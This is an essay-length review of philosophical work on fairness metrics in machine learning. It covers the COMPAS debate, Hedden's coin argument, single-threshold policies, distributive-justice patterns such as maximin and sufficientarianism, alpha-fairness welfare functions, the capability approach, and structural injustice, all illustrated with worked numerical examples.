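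Defenders of counterfactual tests can reply that narrower questions still make sense. For example, whether an employer responds differently to two names is clear and measurable. Researchers can also state which causal paths they consider unfair and let others dispute the list. Kusner and Loftus accept that data alone cannot generally identify the right causal diagram. They also largely agree with the objectors about cases where a characteristic such as ethnic origin affects nearly everything in the diagram. They treat this as a warning sign, because an algorithmic fix would then "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

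Ordinary group metrics compare people who actually carry each label, so they don't require imagining the same person with a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues could therefore test the algorithm without knowing how healthy a Black patient would have been had he been white. They still had to decide what to compare among patients with the same score. The algorithm looked fair when they compared costs and unfair when they compared illnesses.

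## What each metric assumes about fair treatment

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a fair system treats like cases alike, but they disagree about which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to this principle. ProPublica compared defendants who later behaved the same way, while Northpointe compared defendants who received the same rating. Every metric involves a choice about which cases count as alike, and the metric is a good test of fairness only where that choice is morally sound.

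### The claim behind each metric

Demographic parity treats all applicants as alike. It assumes that an institution owes every group the same chance, regardless of who is recorded as qualified. This makes sense if the recorded outcome has no bearing on what people deserve, or if past injustice has distorted the record too badly for it to be relied on. Airport security follows a similar rule by scanning everyone's bag, although passengers do not all pose the same risk.

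Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome. It assumes that every qualified applicant deserves the same chance of selection, because the employer may hold applicants accountable only for their qualifications. Predictive parity assumes that selection should be equally good evidence of being qualified in every group, so that nobody has grounds to distrust the successful applicants from one group. Calibration applies the same assumption to scores.

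In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) connects the metrics to older principles of distribution. His example is a hypothetical parole tool that meets demographic parity because it labels half of each group high-risk, 300 of 600 white prisoners and 100 of 200 Black prisoners. It also meets predictive parity because the high-risk label is right 90% of the time for both groups. But it wrongly labels 17% of the Black prisoners who would not reoffend, compared with 10% of the white ones.

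Someone who thinks designers are responsible only for what they intend can defend this tool, because its designers intended the labels and foresaw the unequal errors but did not intend them. Someone who worries most about the people a system makes worse off will object, because a false positive keeps a harmless person in prison. For a benefit such as a loan, the same critic would focus on false negatives, which deny the benefit to people who deserve it.

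On the libertarian view Leben describes, disparities are acceptable if they are no larger than those that already existed. Here 70% of Black prisoners and 48% of white prisoners reoffend. The gap in false positive rates is smaller than the gap in reoffending when measured in percentage points (7 compared with 22), but larger when measured as a ratio (1.7 compared with 1.4). Whether the libertarian view accepts the gap in false positive rates therefore depends on which measure is used.

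### Effort, circumstance and luck

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) trace the metrics to equality of opportunity, the idea that unequal positions are acceptable if people competed for them on fair terms. Economists who model this idea divide the influences on a person's life into circumstance, which people should not be held responsible for, and effort, which they may be. Parents' income is a circumstance, while talent counts as effort on some views. The paper leaves it to the people affected and to experts to decide which influences count as which.

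It then defines what a fair system should equalize:

advantage = benefit received − benefit deserved on the basis of effort

If a job counts as 1, a qualified applicant the tool rejects has an advantage of −1, an unqualified applicant it selects has an advantage of +1, and everyone else has 0. People who have made equal effort should have the same chances of gaining or losing in this way, whatever their circumstances.

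The main views of equality of opportunity differ over how to compare people. The formal view requires only that employers judge applicants on relevant qualifications. In machine learning, this means removing group labels from the data, without having to satisfy any of the fairness metrics. A hiring tool that ignores sex may still require a degree, even if prejudice kept many women out of university. The Rawlsian view, named after the philosopher John Rawls, requires equal prospects for people with the same ability and willingness to use it. Luck egalitarians add that circumstances also affect effort, so they compare people by how their effort ranks within their own group.

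Suppose years of education stand for effort. Alice and Bob each have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian view, Alice should have the same prospects as Bob because they have the same education. On the luck-egalitarian view, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because she has the most education among the women and he has the most among the men. Bob may then end up with a worse job than Alice.

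Heidari and colleagues show that each metric follows from one of these views once we say what people deserve and what they receive.

| Metric | Benefit deserved | Benefit received | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error | Rawlsian |
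| Predictive parity, for selections and rejections | The predicted outcome | The true outcome | Luck-egalitarian |

Equalized odds follows from comparing qualified and unqualified applicants separately. Among qualified applicants, advantage is 0 for those selected and −1 for those rejected, so equal prospects mean equal true positive rates. Among unqualified applicants, it is +1 for those selected and 0 for those rejected, so equal prospects mean equal false positive rates. If everyone deserves the same, all applicants belong to one class, and equal prospects mean equal selection rates. Equal accuracy is hard to justify this way because it counts a mistake in someone's favor the same as a mistake against them.

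The entry for predictive parity looks odd because it uses a prediction to measure what someone deserves, but Heidari and colleagues give an example where this is plausible. An online course predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass a hard oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. Students are responsible for how they studied, passing is the benefit, and a "pass" prediction should be equally reliable for every group. Hiring fits this pattern much less well because the benefit is the job itself.

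The proof also defines rank loosely, giving everyone with a positive prediction one rank and everyone else the other. The hiring tool selects 45 of 100 people from group A and 24 of 100 from group B, so someone 30th from the top would be selected in group A but not in group B. Those two people would count as equals in a strict comparison of ranks, but predictive parity doesn't compare them.

Still, the mapping shows that equalized odds and predictive parity rest on different claims about what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these claims is acceptable in a given setting. If so, there is little reason to regret the impossibility theorems' finding that a system cannot satisfy both metrics. The mapping also shows why a distorted record, such as one based on past salaries, undermines equalized odds, which uses the record as the measure of what people deserve.

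### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that almost none of the metrics is necessary for fairness in any setting. He imagines giving each person a biased coin at random and then randomly sending each person to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the chance on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

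Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
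| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. It meets only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, calibration within groups, which holds because every score is the coin's true chance of landing heads. Yet the predictor ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other predictor could do better. A perfectly fair predictor cannot violate a criterion that is necessary for fairness. This predictor seems perfectly fair and violates ten criteria, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary.

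The violations arise because most people in room A are clear cases, while everyone in room B has a coin with a probability fairly close to 0.5. Average error rates depend on people far from the cutoff as well as on how the system treats those near it, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality.

Hedden gives some independent support for calibration. If the same score meant different probabilities in different groups, anyone using it would have to interpret it differently depending on a person's group. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that violating the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong.

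### Which premise the replies hit

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Heitz and colleagues, 2022) objects that the predictor in Hedden's argument learns about each person from that person's own coin, whereas machine learning predicts what someone will do from data about similar people. The paper argues that this difference matters morally. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) notes that we could toss one coin a thousand times to learn its bias, but that doing the same with a person is almost impossible. She grants that Hedden's argument is correct but denies that it applies to most machine learning.

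This reply limits the conclusion without refuting the premises. It also has to address Hedden's second example, in which real people with real histories go to the two rooms at random and an algorithm predicts whether they will repay a loan. That algorithm could have learned from other people's data. But Hedden assumes that its score is exactly right for every individual, which no trained model achieves. Hertweck accepts that the reply leaves open whether the criteria are necessary for ordinary systems.

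Another objection is that nothing happens to anyone in the coin example. Hedden answers that if only decisions can be unfair, we should apply the criteria to decisions rather than predictions. He adds that attaching prizes to the predictions would not make the example unfair. But the use of a prediction affects how much its errors matter. A false positive that sends someone to jail is a serious wrong, while one that gives someone extra support may be harmless. A fair prediction can also lead to an unfair allocation. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores, and found that the judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, a gap that recalibrating the scores would not fix. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that the statistical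 properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

The strongest reply to Hedden is that he assigns people to rooms at random, whereas race and class affect which features people have and how well a model can detect them. The philosopher Grant, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, points out that a poor person who would repay a loan often lacks the usual evidence of it, such as a good address. Lazar and Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Neither objection applies to Hedden's coin example, because people's rooms did not affect which coins they received and no better prediction was available. So Hedden has shown that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it may still require them where past injustice explains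 the difference in error rates.

Calibration has critics too. Hu objects that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will not be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfect. For example, ten people in room B have a score of 0.6, and six of them get heads. If those six come from one town and the other four from another, the score is miscalibrated for both towns. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. If he is right, fairness may not require any of the statistical criteria.

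### What unequal errors can reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more modest role for error rates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Any cutoff for jailing people reflects a judgment about how bad it is to jail someone harmless compared with freeing someone dangerous. She argues that fairness requires weighing those two mistakes the same way for Black and white defendants, so she looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group.

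ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for every Black reoffender it missed, compared with about 0.8 white defendants for every white reoffender it missed. One possible explanation is that the system, or the people who set its cutoff, gave less weight to wrongly flagging a Black defendant than a white one.

Hellman regards such a gap as only a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. For example, the hiring tool has the same error rates in both groups, but it makes 5 false positives and 10 false negatives in group A, and 8 false positives and 4 false negatives in group B. This position is compatible with Hedden's. For an auditor, a large gap is a reason to check the cutoff, the base rates and the quality of the data for each group.

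### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error-rate parity is a poor way to detect discrimination or design policy. In a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel proposes that treating people with similar risks similarly is often better, which in practice means using one risk threshold for everyone.

The case for using the same risk cutoff for everyone is strong when a decision has a single clear aim. Suppose a judge can hold 100 defendants before trial and wants to prevent as much crime as possible. The best choice is the 100 with the highest risk. If the judge used a cutoff of 60% for one group and 40% for another to equalize false positive rates, some people with a 45% risk would be in jail while others with a 55% risk went free. Swapping them would prevent more crime without jailing more people.

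Goel also warns that parity can harm the groups it is meant to protect. A bank that equalizes approval rates by lending to people with a 50% chance of repayment will leave half of those borrowers in default, with damaged credit. If the extra crime from a higher jail cutoff happens mostly in the neighborhoods where the released defendants live, it harms their neighbors. In the coin example, nobody can improve the predictions for room B, so equalizing the error rates means making worse predictions for room A.

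Goel thinks calibrated scores can still be unfair. A lender could score people only by neighborhood and ignore their incomes. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood repay at equal rates, the scores are calibrated by race, but the lender still turns away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

The argument for one threshold also depends on errors harming everyone equally. Suppose releasing someone who goes on to offend does 10 units of harm and jailing someone does 4. Jail then prevents more harm than it causes when the risk of offending is above 40%. If poorer defendants tend to lose their jobs and homes when jailed, so that jail does them 6 units of harm, their threshold should be 60%. The philosopher Long defends different thresholds on these grounds.

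A 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that, for colleges that value both academic preparation and a diverse student body, policies meeting common fairness criteria are almost always worse than some alternative on both counts. This result counts against parity constraints, but it does not favor a single threshold, because a college that values diversity may do best with different thresholds for different groups. The paper argues more generally that institutions should choose a policy by its consequences.

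### Whether fairness costs accuracy in criminal justice

Corbett-Davies, Goel and others argued in 2017 that, at least in theory, a risk tool must sacrifice some public safety to satisfy the usual fairness criteria. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, using COMPAS data. They found that being Black raised the risk score by 12% to 19% among people whose recorded characteristics were otherwise similar. In the original ratings, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk. A standard model trained on those ratings raised the figure to 2.66.

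They then searched for models that satisfied demographic parity or equalized odds, and checked the predictions for 1,244 people against records of who was rearrested within two years. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Model | Group | Rearrested people rated high-risk | Other people rated high-risk | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | Black | 59% | 18% | 73% |
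| | Others | 31% | 6% | 76% |
| With demographic parity | Black | 5% | 1% | 59% |
| | Others | 4% | Under 1% | 72% |
| Before equalized odds | Black | 76% | 27% | 75% |
| | Others | 50% | 10% | 78% |
| With equalized odds | Black | 49% | 8% | 74% |
| | Others | 28% | 3% | 78% |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that accuracy fell when measured against arrest records, but they object to using arrests for any offense as the standard when courts are mainly concerned with violent crime. Some criminologists they cite estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offense. If a fairness constraint offsets that bias, some of the predictions counted as errors are corrections to a biased record.

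That reasoning is sound, but the demographic parity model is weak evidence for it. The model reached parity by rating almost everyone low-risk, flagging only 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others. It also missed 171 of the 179 non-Black people who were rearrested, and police bias against Black people cannot explain those misses.

The case for the equalized odds model is stronger. It made only eight more mistakes than the model before it, wrongly rating 102 fewer people as high-risk but missing 110 more who were rearrested. Whether it was an improvement depends on how one weighs the two errors. It did not fully equalize the error rates on the rearrest data, but it narrowed the gap in wrong high-risk ratings from 17 percentage points to 5. The counts do not separate violent offenses from minor ones, so they cannot show how much either model would reduce safety.

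The two sides agree more about arrest data than their conclusions suggest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work that Goel co-wrote on how heavy policing distorts risk scores. Suppose police arrest 60% of offenders in one area and 30% in another, and never arrest anyone innocent. A 24% risk of rearrest then means a 40% chance of offending in the first area and an 80% chance in the second. A single threshold on rearrest risk would treat these people alike, although its purpose is to treat people alike when they are equally likely to offend.

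## Turning theories of distributive justice into fairness constraints

Most fairness metrics count decisions without measuring how they affect people. They also require equality between groups, which a bank can achieve as easily by rejecting more people from the favored group as by approving more from the other. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for building metrics that avoid both problems. The designer specifies what each decision is worth to the person who receives it, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to benefit and what pattern the benefits should follow.

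### From decisions to their consequences

Utility here means a number for how much a decision benefits or harms the person concerned. A yes-or-no decision D and a yes-or-no outcome Y can combine in four ways, and the designer gives each combination a weight:

U = w₁₁ × D × Y + w₁₀ × D × (1 − Y) + w₀₁ × (1 − D) × Y + w₀₀ × (1 − D) × (1 − Y)

The first subscript is the decision and the second is the outcome, so w₁₀ is the utility of someone the hiring tool selects who turns out to be unqualified.

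The next choice is which groups to compare. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) requires that group membership plausibly influence the prediction or the outcome, at least indirectly. Race meets this condition in a racist society. Hedden's coin example assigns people to rooms at random, so the rooms fail the condition, and the example does not count against metrics that compare only groups that meet it.

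The designer then picks a claim differentiator, J, a feature that gives people equal claims to the benefit, such as need, merit or the true outcome. E(A) is the expected utility of people in group A who have the relevant claim, and E(B) is the equivalent for group B. Finally, the designer chooses a pattern of justice.

| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | E(A) = E(B) |
| Maximin | The lower of E(A) and E(B) is as high as any available policy can make it |
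| Prioritarian | k × (the lower figure) + (the higher figure) is as large as possible, with k above 1 |
| Sufficientarian | E(A) and E(B) are both at least t |

The standard metrics all use the egalitarian pattern and differ in whose utility they compare.

| Metric | People with a claim | Their expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × selection rate |
| Equal true positive rates | Qualified people | w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × TPR |
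| Equal false positive rates | Unqualified people | w₀₀ + (w₁₀ − w₀₀) × FPR |
| Predictive parity | Selected people | w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × PPV |

For demographic parity, selection has utility w₁ and rejection has utility w₀, regardless of the outcome. Equalized odds combines the two middle rows. If the weights are the same for both groups and the two weights in a row differ, the groups' expected utilities are equal exactly when their rates are equal.

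As the table shows, a bank that equalizes true positive rates for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that the harm to borrowers who default does not matter.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring consequences with an imaginary cancer drug. A patient who takes it without side effects has a healthy year, which is given a utility of 0. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a healthy year, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected utility of −0.8 × (1 − p), which is better than −0.4 only when p is above 0.5. The hospital therefore treats the patients whose p is above 0.5. These patients include fewer people from a minority group, whose members have more side effects because the clinical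 trials did not represent them.

To reach demographic parity, the hospital could treat minority patients with a p of 0.3, who would then lose 0.56 of a year on average instead of 0.4. It could also turn away majority patients with a p of 0.7, who would lose 0.4 instead of 0.24. Both changes harm those patients and help no other patient.

The example is convenient because the hospital's cutoff happens to be the best one for patients. If costs led the hospital to treat only patients with a p above 0.7, extending treatment to minority patients with a p between 0.5 and 0.7 would help them, so requiring parity could do some good.

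### Three policies and four patterns

Suppose a city is deciding how to allocate places on a job-training program between two groups of equal size. It has three policies to choose from, with these expected utilities:

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Open: places go to the people with the highest test scores | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reserved: the city sets some places aside for group B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
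| Reduced: the city cuts group A's places and gives group B nothing more | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Moving from Open to Reduced is leveling down, since group A loses 0.20 and group B gains nothing. Reduced and Reserved score the same on an egalitarian metric, because the gap between the groups is zero under both.

| Pattern | Open | Reserved | Reduced | Acceptable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (gap) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Reserved or Reduced |
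| Maximin (lower figure) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Reserved |
| Prioritarian, k = 2 (weighted sum) | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.20 | Open |
| Prioritarian, k = 4 (weighted sum) | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.00 | Reserved |
| Sufficientarian, t = 0.42 (lower figure) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Reserved |
| Sufficientarian, t = 0.40 (lower figure) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Any of the three |

Moving from Open to Reserved means that group A loses 0.15 and group B gains 0.05, so prioritarianism favors the move only if k is greater than 3, that is, if a gain to the worse-off group counts more than three times as much as an equal loss to the other group. The theory gives more weight to the worse-off but doesn't specify how much more. Sufficientarianism doesn't specify its threshold either, and here a difference of 0.02 determines whether Open is acceptable. A city could therefore choose whichever weight or threshold justifies the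 policy it already wanted.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reviews the arguments for each pattern. Egalitarians start from people's equal moral worth and conclude that anyone who claims a larger share owes the others a reason they could accept. The usual objection is that a strict egalitarian must prefer giving two people 1 unit each to giving one of them 1 and the other 10. Sufficientarians care whether people have enough, so the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire doesn't trouble them. But they have little to say about inequality above the threshold, and Kuppler and colleagues report the criticism that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A threshold can also permit leveling down. In the city's choice, Reduced passes a threshold of 0.40 even though Open is better for group A and no worse for group B.

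Baumann and colleagues suggest combining patterns to prevent leveling down, for example by requiring equality but guaranteeing each group at least what it would have had without any fairness rule. If the city would otherwise have chosen Open, this guarantee rules out Reduced. It also rules out Reserved, because group A would fall from 0.60 to 0.45. The guarantee therefore prevents any redistribution from the better-off group, not only pointless losses.

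The problem also arises outside hypothetical examples. The dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

None of the four patterns can express a theory such as Robert Nozick's, which judges a distribution by whether people justly acquired what they have. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to turn such a theory into a formula.

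### Weighing everyone's welfare

The procedure counts only what people gain or lose through the decision, not how well off they already are. If a program were worth 0.40 to wealthy applicants and 0.60 to poor ones, maximin would require the city to do more for the wealthy. Rawls, who made maximin famous, intended something very different, because his theory concerns people's prospects in life as a whole.

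Economists avoid this problem with a social welfare function, a formula that gives a single score to a whole distribution of utility and can include what people start with. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, proposed that AI systems should maximize such a function directly, and found in a mortgage example that doing so can also bring groups closer to parity. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, reversed the question and asked when maximizing welfare would produce parity. They used a family of functions known as alpha fairness:

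W = the sum over all people of u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or of log u when α = 1

Here u is a person's utility, which must be positive, and α is zero or more. When α is 0, W is total utility. As α rises, gains to people who are badly off count for more, and as α approaches infinity the formula becomes maximin. The case where α is 1 is called proportional fairness. The mathematician John Nash derived it from a set of axioms about bargaining in 1950, and engineers use it to share out network capacity.

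Suppose one applicant has a utility of 2 and would gain 0.8 from a loan, while a poorer one has a utility of 1 and would gain 0.5. Maximizing total utility favors lending to the richer applicant, but proportional fairness favors the poorer one, because the loan would raise the poorer applicant's utility by 50% and the richer applicant's by only 40%. Proportional fairness is closer than the weight k to prioritarianism as philosophers usually state it, because the value of helping someone depends on how badly off they are, not on whether they are the worst off.

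Chen and colleagues modeled an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one with a lower starting utility. In one scenario, being selected is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 to advantaged applicants but only between 0.2 and 1 to disadvantaged ones. This could happen if employers are less likely to hire disadvantaged people after an interview. When 60% of applicants can be selected, equal selection rates maximize welfare at α = 0.833. At α = 1, the best policy selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged one. Chen and colleagues found this in most of their cases and concluded that parity is often a rather modest demand.

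The result reverses when selection can harm people. In a mortgage scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan, for instance because they would default and lose their homes. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, parity is not optimal for any value of α, because it would require lending to people whom the loan would harm.

The study is less persuasive about the metrics that use outcomes. It finds that predictive parity is rarely useful, because when places are scarce nearly everyone selected in either group is qualified. But this result depends on assuming that the institution ranks people perfectly within each group, so nobody unqualified gets in ahead of a qualified person from the same group. Real systems make such mistakes, and predictive parity is meant to compare them across groups.

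The formula also doesn't determine how much priority the worse-off should have, since somebody must still choose α. Chen and colleagues say they are exploring the consequences of alpha fairness, not defending it. A given α also means different things in different cases. When applied to the group averages in the city's training program, proportional fairness selects Open, and alpha fairness selects Reserved only when α is above about 5.7.

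### Counting what people can do

Every pattern of distribution applies to some good, and a metric that counts loans or interviews treats them as equally useful to everyone. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that measures of resources leave out "what these good things do to human beings". He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be.

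*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), a simulation of homelessness policy, distinguishes conversion factors, capabilities and functionings. Conversion factors are characteristics that help people turn resources into capabilities. For example, a working ramp at a station lets a wheelchair user turn a train ticket into a journey. Capabilities are the resulting opportunities, such as being able to get to work from the edge of a city, and functionings are what people end up doing. The distinction between capabilities and functionings matters because, as *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains, people should be able to make choices that matter to them. Someone who turns down a job and someone who has no way of getting to it are both unemployed, but only the first had a choice, and administrative data usually don't record that difference.

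*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies this criticism to hiring platforms that send applicants online tests. Suppose a platform invites 100 sighted applicants and 100 blind ones, but the test works poorly with screen readers, the software that turns a page into speech or braille. If 90 of the sighted applicants but only 30 of the blind ones can complete it, the invitations satisfy demographic parity without giving the two groups anything close to equal opportunity. Sending three times as many invitations to blind applicants would even out the number able to finish, but it would not help those who cannot use the test and need a different one.

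Baumann and colleagues allow for such differences by letting the weights in the utility formula vary by group. An invitation could then be worth 0.9 to a sighted applicant and 0.3 to a blind one. This would reveal the disparity, but it would also assign the group's average value to every blind applicant, including those who can use the test without difficulty.

Lundgard's other example shows why designers cannot work out these values alone. Researchers applied Rawls's difference principle to predictive text, improving its accuracy for African American English with some loss of accuracy for standard American English. Speakers of the dialect might welcome better suggestions, or they might find it insulting for a phone to imitate them. The researchers tested the system by asking anonymous online workers to respond as if they spoke the dialect, so the study could not show which reaction was more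 common.

Defenders of Rawls reply that a standard of justice must be public, meaning that anyone can check whether an institution meets it. Income is easy to check. Capabilities require information about people's health, homes and disabilities that they may not want to share, and comparisons between very different lives can be hard to verify. Capability theorists also insist on several measures that can't be added into one total, since mobility does not make up for a lack of safety. This makes capabilities hard to use in the formulas above, which all need a single number for each person.

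The idea of capabilities may be most useful for giving meaning to a threshold. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Kuppler and colleagues cite, holds that people should have enough to take part in society as equals, free from coercion and domination. The city can use this standard to decide what evidence to look for, though not to choose between 0.40 and 0.42.

### A different rule for each good

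The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought it was a mistake to look for a single rule for distributing all goods. In his view, how a community should distribute a good depends on how it understands that good, so a community that sees health care as something people need should distribute it by need. Injustice arises when success in one area leads to success in another without a good reason, as when people get better medical treatment because they are wealthy. Some connections are legitimate, such as allocating jobs based on education.

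In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga turns this into questions for choosing a metric: what goods does the system distribute, what rule is right for each good, and which areas of society do the distributor and the recipients represent? For a system already in use, Wielinga also asks what rule it follows in practice. The question about the distributor can rule out a system before anyone measures it. For example, a government algorithm that assigned romantic partners would be objectionable even if its error rates were equal.

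Wielinga's main example is an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections and may flag those without a university education more often than graduates. The algorithm distributes money, but can also distribute suspicion and distress. If the rule for benefits is need, wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm, so the agency should make as few false accusations as possible. Wielinga concludes that equal rates of false accusation are the best approximation among the standard metrics.

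Equal error rates only approximate distribution by need. Suppose one system wrongly flags 2% of honest graduates and 3% of honest non-graduates, while another wrongly flags 10% of both. Requiring equal error rates favors the second system, which accuses far more innocent people, whereas distribution by need favors the first. Walzer's approach therefore gives a better reason for limiting false accusations than for equalizing them, and a maximum rate for every group would follow from it more directly.

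Wielinga also concedes that people in large, diverse societies may not share an understanding of each good. Race and gender are not goods that anyone distributes, so a theory about keeping goods separate does not easily accommodate them, although denying someone benefits because of race would still violate it.

### Why group averages can mislead

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi worked on the framework with Baumann but later criticized a step it takes for granted. Most theories of distributive justice are about individuals, but the formulas replace each individual's utility with a group's average. Their 2024 paper, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argues that the result can contradict the theory it is supposed to express.

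Their clearest counterexample concerns sufficiency. Suppose everyone needs 5 units of food to survive. In one town, 95 of 100 people have 5.1 units and the other 5 have none, so the average is 4.85. In another, 95 people have 4.9 units and the other 5 have 20, so the average is 5.66. A sufficiency rule applied to averages would approve only the second town, even though 95 people starve there and only 5 starve in the first.

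The same doubt applies to the city's training program. Reserved gives each group an average of 0.45, above the threshold of 0.42, but most members of either group could still fall below the threshold.

Hertweck and colleagues propose two separate tests. The first measures how close a system comes to the chosen ideal for individuals, for example by the share of people who have enough. The second compares groups to see whether the failures fall mainly on one of them. A system can pass one test and fail the other. If 95% of a population has enough and the remaining 5% all belong to one minority, the system does well on the first test but fails the second. If only 1% of each group has enough, it passes the second test even though almost everyone is in need. On this account, a group fairness metric shows which groups are most affected when a distribution falls short of the ideal, but not whether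 the distribution is just.

This makes the role of metrics smaller but easier to defend. An institution could still level down by letting more people in one group fall short until the share of people who have enough is equal across groups. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an alternative from Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell called "leveling up", which sets a minimum for every group. For example, an agency might have to ensure that at least 90% of each group has enough. It would comply if it reached 100% in one group and 90% in the other, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that gap is unjust.

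### Just decisions and accurate predictions

Kuppler and colleagues think that much of this work applies principles of justice to predictions when it should apply them mainly to decisions. They separate the prediction, which should describe the world as it is, from the decision, which should move the world closer to how it ought to be. In their view, a prediction is fair if it is accurate for each individual, and nearly all the moral questions are about the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

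Their example is an employment agency that predicts who will still be out of work in six months and offers those people training. Suppose discrimination by employers means that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men will remain unemployed, and the agency has 100 places. With accurate predictions, it offers 60 places to women and 40 to men. If it requires the predictions to satisfy demographic parity, they no longer show the effect of discrimination that the agency is trying to correct. It then offers 50 places to each group, so at least 10 women who need training miss out and at least 10 men who do not need it are offered a place.

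The argument is a good reason not to adjust predictions to make groups look alike, but it makes the two tasks seem easier to separate than they are. No real prediction is accurate for everyone. Kuppler and colleagues answer that everyone should face the same chance of error, whatever their circumstances, because nobody deserves a less accurate prediction than anyone else. But missing someone who needs training may be much worse than offering a place to someone who would have found work anyway, and an agency that thinks so has good reason to accept more of the second error to avoid the first. Accuracy also helps little if the algorithm predicts the wrong thing, as the health-care algorithm did.

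The separation also relies on what Kuppler and colleagues call a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker". Baumann describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on employment potential. It systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programs. The scores may have described the Austrian labor market quite accurately, and an agency that distributed support by need could have used the same scores to put those people first.

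## Correcting for unjust starting conditions

If the training in Kuppler and colleagues' employment example works, fewer women will be out of work next year, and the agency will be scoring a different population. Most fairness metrics cover only one round of decisions, so they don't measure such changes.

### Structural injustice and the single decision

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for cases in which the normal working of institutions exposes large groups of people to domination or deprivation while giving others a wide range of opportunities. This kind of injustice can't be traced to a single decision. In Young's best-known example, Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she buys a car and looks farther out. She finds a place, but the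 landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she has spent her savings on the car. She may end up homeless even though everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her politely.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that fairness metrics, which mostly derive from theories of distribution, cannot detect structural injustice because they compare groups' shares and leave out the social processes behind them. For example, a bank that approves 30% of single mothers who apply for a loan and 30% of all other applicants satisfies demographic parity, even if few single mothers apply because high rents have kept most of them from saving a deposit.

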